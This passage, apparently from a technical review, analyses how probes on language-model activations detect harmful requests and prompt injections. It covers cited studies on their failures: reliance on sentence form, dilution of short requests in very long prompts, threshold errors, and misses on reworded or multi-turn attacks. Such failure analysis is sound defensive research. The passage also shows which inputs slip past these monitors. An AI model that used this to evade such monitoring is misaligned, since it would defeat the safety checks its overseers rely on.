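To find out what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short phrases. Most of these classifiers were more than 95% accurate on prompts from the training datasets. This shows that vocabulary alone is enough to separate the datasets, but not that the probes relied on it.

GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned ones. This is good evidence that sentence form contributes heavily to the score.

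The probes may still respond to harmfulness. Suppose a probe flags 99% of the originals and 75% of the cleaned versions. If both sets of scores are Gaussian with equal spread, the probe separates the originals from the cleaned versions with an AUROC of 0.88. A mean difference that combined a harmfulness vector with a larger sentence-form vector would produce this result, because both versions of a prompt share the same form and most of them score well above the threshold. The AUROC between originals and cleaned versions would measure how much of the harmfulness vector the probe contains.

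After GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, up from 21% to 37%. This is consistent with the probes relying on sentence form, but the comparison doesn't include reworded versions of the harmful originals, so rewording might move harmful prompts below the threshold too.

The last test used harmless XSTest prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. The threshold could again be the main source of error, as it was when *Train Once, Transfer Where?* applied a mean-difference probe to the same prompts.

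The choice of layer made little difference. Probes at the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on cleaned prompts, so the problem isn't specific to one fitting method. All three were trained on the same data, which had the same correlated attributes.

When asked directly, three of the language models correctly classified at least 96% of the prompts in HarmBench, AdvBench, Alpaca and Dolly. Their activations therefore probably contain a usable signal somewhere, and probes trained on more varied prompts would probably detect more of it.

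### Perfect transfer between prompt injections

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, report the opposite extreme. They wanted to detect injected instructions in text that a model has to translate, summarise or otherwise process. Their probes use attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones, in place of activation vectors. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention. For each head, they measured how the last token of the prompt divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the text to be processed:

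$$\rho = \frac{\text{attention to instructions}}{\text{attention to instructions} + \text{attention to text}} .$$

The researchers then used a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, which selected about ten useful heads. They trained one such probe on each of six types of attack against Qwen3-8B and tested each probe on all six types. They did this in four settings that differed in the task and in how strongly the developer's prompt warned against injections. All 144 AUROCs were 1.000.

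Most of these attack templates require the model's entire response to be exactly some given text, and every template ends with the same sentences forbidding any other output, which the clean texts lack. Any vector of attention ratios that marks this wording contributes to the source and target mean differences with the same sign and nearly the same size. The theory predicts good transfer in that case, so the result supports the theory, but only for a mild shift.

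An AUROC can also stay at 1.000 when a probe's SNR drops sharply. If a probe has an SNR of 10 on the attack type it was trained on and the mean difference turns by 60 degrees on another, the SNR falls to 5 but the AUROC still rounds to 1.000. Qin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the predicted probabilities matched the labels. The match stayed good across attack types and was best for a probe trained on a mixture of all six, which suggests that thresholds would carry over too.

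A harder test would use attacks that share no wording with the training attacks, and harmless texts that contain instructions, such as an email asking for a reply by Friday. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* reports that both kinds of probe already did worse when moved between two separately collected sets of injections.

A probe that transfers perfectly to new attack types can still predict a related label poorly. Many injections fail because the model ignores them, and an operator may want to block only those that would succeed. Among attacked prompts, the score for the presence of an injection predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.707, while probes trained on success reached 0.953. This is concept shift, and changing the threshold would not fix it.

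*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) deliberately tested probes on new wording, but Mitra announced in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The study tested logistic probes for one family of jailbreaks on 20 new templates. Half of them kept the tone of the training templates but used different words, and half changed the tone as well. The paper originally reported that probes at the earliest layers mostly failed on new wording while those at later layers mostly worked, which would suggest that the early probes depended on particular tokens. Given the errors, this pattern is not evidence either way, although the design would be a good way to separate wording from meaning.

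### How averaging dilutes a short request

Long inputs cause a failure that can happen even if the new attack uses exactly the same words as the training data. Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens, of which $k$ belong to a harmful request. Let $h$ be the average activation of the request's tokens and $b$ that of all the others. The average over the whole prompt is

$$\bar{x} = b + \frac{k}{n}(h - b).$$

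If harmless prompts average $b$, the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts is $\frac{k}{n}(h-b)$. Adding harmless text shortens this vector but doesn't change its direction. The numerator of the SNR shrinks in proportion, and the AUROC falls toward 0.5 but not below it.

For example, let a request of 50 tokens score 4 points higher per token than harmless text. In a 100-token prompt, it raises the average score by 2, so a builder would put the threshold at 1. If the averages of different prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5 at every length, the same probe performs as follows:

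| Tokens in the prompt | Gap in average score | AUROC | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Assuming a constant spread is pessimistic. If all the variation came from independent noise in each token, averaging over more tokens would also reduce the spread, and the SNR would fall only with the square root of the length. Going from 100 tokens to a million would still divide it by 100, from 4 to 0.04. Real prompts probably fall somewhere between constant spread and independent noise, because two programs or two novels differ in ways that don't average out.

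The padding's average activation may also differ from that of the harmless text in the training data. This would shift the scores of harmful and harmless long prompts in the same direction, causing a threshold error in addition to the loss of separation.

A difference-of-means probe on averaged activations would be affected in the same way as a logistic one, because the problem doesn't depend on how the researcher chose the direction. Adding long prompts to the difference-of-means probe's training data wouldn't help much, since in this model they contribute a scaled-down copy of a vector the probe already has.

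### The same probe with two scoring rules

The Gemini experiments of Kramár and colleagues allow a fairly direct check of whether dilution made their token-averaged linear probe miss nearly every attack in very long prompts. If it did, the probe should still respond to the request's tokens, and a score based on a short stretch of text should detect the attacks.

They tested such a score. They trained a linear probe in the same way, on averages over short prompts, but in use they kept a running average in which each new token counts for half. The prompt's score was the highest value that this running average reached. The table compares the two rules. I​t includes AUROCs estimated from the error rates with the binormal formula, assuming equal spreads:

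| Inputs | Scoring rule | Attacks missed | False alarms | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short security-related prompts | Average | 13.7% | 11.4% | 0.95 |
| Short security-related prompts | Highest running average | 11.4% | 16.8% | 0.94 |
| Security-related conversations | Average | 63.3% | 8.2% | 0.77 |
| Security-related conversations | Highest running average | 5.4% | 75.4% | 0.74 |
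| Very long prompts | Average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.56 |
| Very long prompts | Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 0.99 |

Changing the scoring rule restored detection on very long prompts. The AUROC estimate of 0.99 depends on the Gaussian assumption, but the bounds given earlier put it at 0.85 or higher for any distribution. This recovery is strong evidence that the probe had failed because of dilution rather than a rotated direction, since a new rule for combining tokens would not have helped a probe whose direction no longer matched the attacks.

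On the conversations, the share of missed attacks falls from 63% to 5% with the new rule, but false alarms rise from 8% to 75% and the estimated AUROC hardly changes. The rule seems to have moved scores for both classes past the threshold without separating the classes any better. The attacks start innocently and become malicious over several turns, while the harmless conversations discuss security throughout without becoming malicious, so a single stretch of text may not be enough to tell them apart. Scores for both classes would show whether any threshold works well here.

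Both rules used thresholds chosen only on short prompts, so large threshold errors on the other inputs are unsurprising. Errors were much smaller on ordinary short traffic. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on harmless prompts unrelated to programming and tested them on programming requests. No probe flagged more than 1.9% of these requests.

### Why taking the highest score raises false alarms

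The long harmless prompts were programming requests from that same short test set, padded with code. With the highest running average, padding raised the false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 13.6%. With the plain average, the rate fell from 1.05% to 0.5%.

A maximum over more tokens has more chances to be high by accident. Suppose a threshold gives 1% false alarms on harmless texts of 1,000 tokens. A million tokens contain 1,000 such texts, and if their scores were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

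$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%.$$

Neighbouring stretches of code resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller, but it can still be severe. One of the more elaborate probes, which sums the highest token scores from 20 detectors, caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

Unlike dilution, this is partly a threshold error, which an operator could correct using only unlabelled long prompts, by setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths. Recall would then depend on how far the request's own tokens score above the highest-scoring harmless ones.

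Which rule has the lower combined error depends on the weight given to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues report a combined test error of 6.18% for the plain average and 8.63% for the other rule, even though the plain average misses nearly every long attack. Their formula gives missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the plain average would have the higher error, at 12.3% compared with 8.5%.

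### Better architecture or more varied data

The alternative to a new scoring rule is to let the probe learn which tokens matter. An attention probe computes a weighted average of token scores, with weights that depend on the activations, so it can in principle give a short request most of the weight. Kramár and colleagues trained one version on short prompts and another with very long prompts added. A third probe, trained only on short prompts, computes the weighted average within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

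| Probe | Long prompts in training | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed in conversations | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention within windows | No | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

Weighting tokens wasn't enough by itself, because the first probe had learned its weights on short prompts, where it never had to ignore a million tokens of code. Either training on long prompts or using a windowed design solved most of the problem. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory, so the windowed design is more practical.

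Neither change did much for the other attacks. Both attention probes and the windowed probe had conversations in their training data, but they missed from a quarter to slightly over a third of the attacks in conversations. They also missed over a third of the reworded attacks, short prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten so that the request became a natural part of a story. A request in a story may have a different vector from a direct one, which would reduce or rotate the mean difference. This is a more likely reason for the misses than the harmless text that a story adds, which the windowed probe should have handled. An AUROC for reworded attacks against harmless stories could test this, since the published miss rates don't separate the two kinds of error.

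Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and training on diverse data. The evidence that architecture matters is good. The best architecture had a combined test error of 2.5% for a typical random starting point, compared with 6.4% for the averaged linear probe, whereas picking the best of 100 starting points usually improved the error by only about 0.3 points. The evidence for diverse data is weaker, because the main comparison changes the training data only for the attention probe, and only by adding long prompts. Measuring what the conversations and the harmless security questions contributed would require retraining the same probe without each of them in turn.

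For difference-of-means probes, these results suggest computing the class averages over short spans and scoring a long prompt span by span. That should prevent dilution, because the probe is linear and padding doesn't change its direction. It wouldn't help with conversations whose intent emerges gradually, or with requests that have a new vector. If an adversary optimises prompts against the probe, the target distribution is no longer fixed, so error rates measured on earlier samples can't be used to predict future ones.
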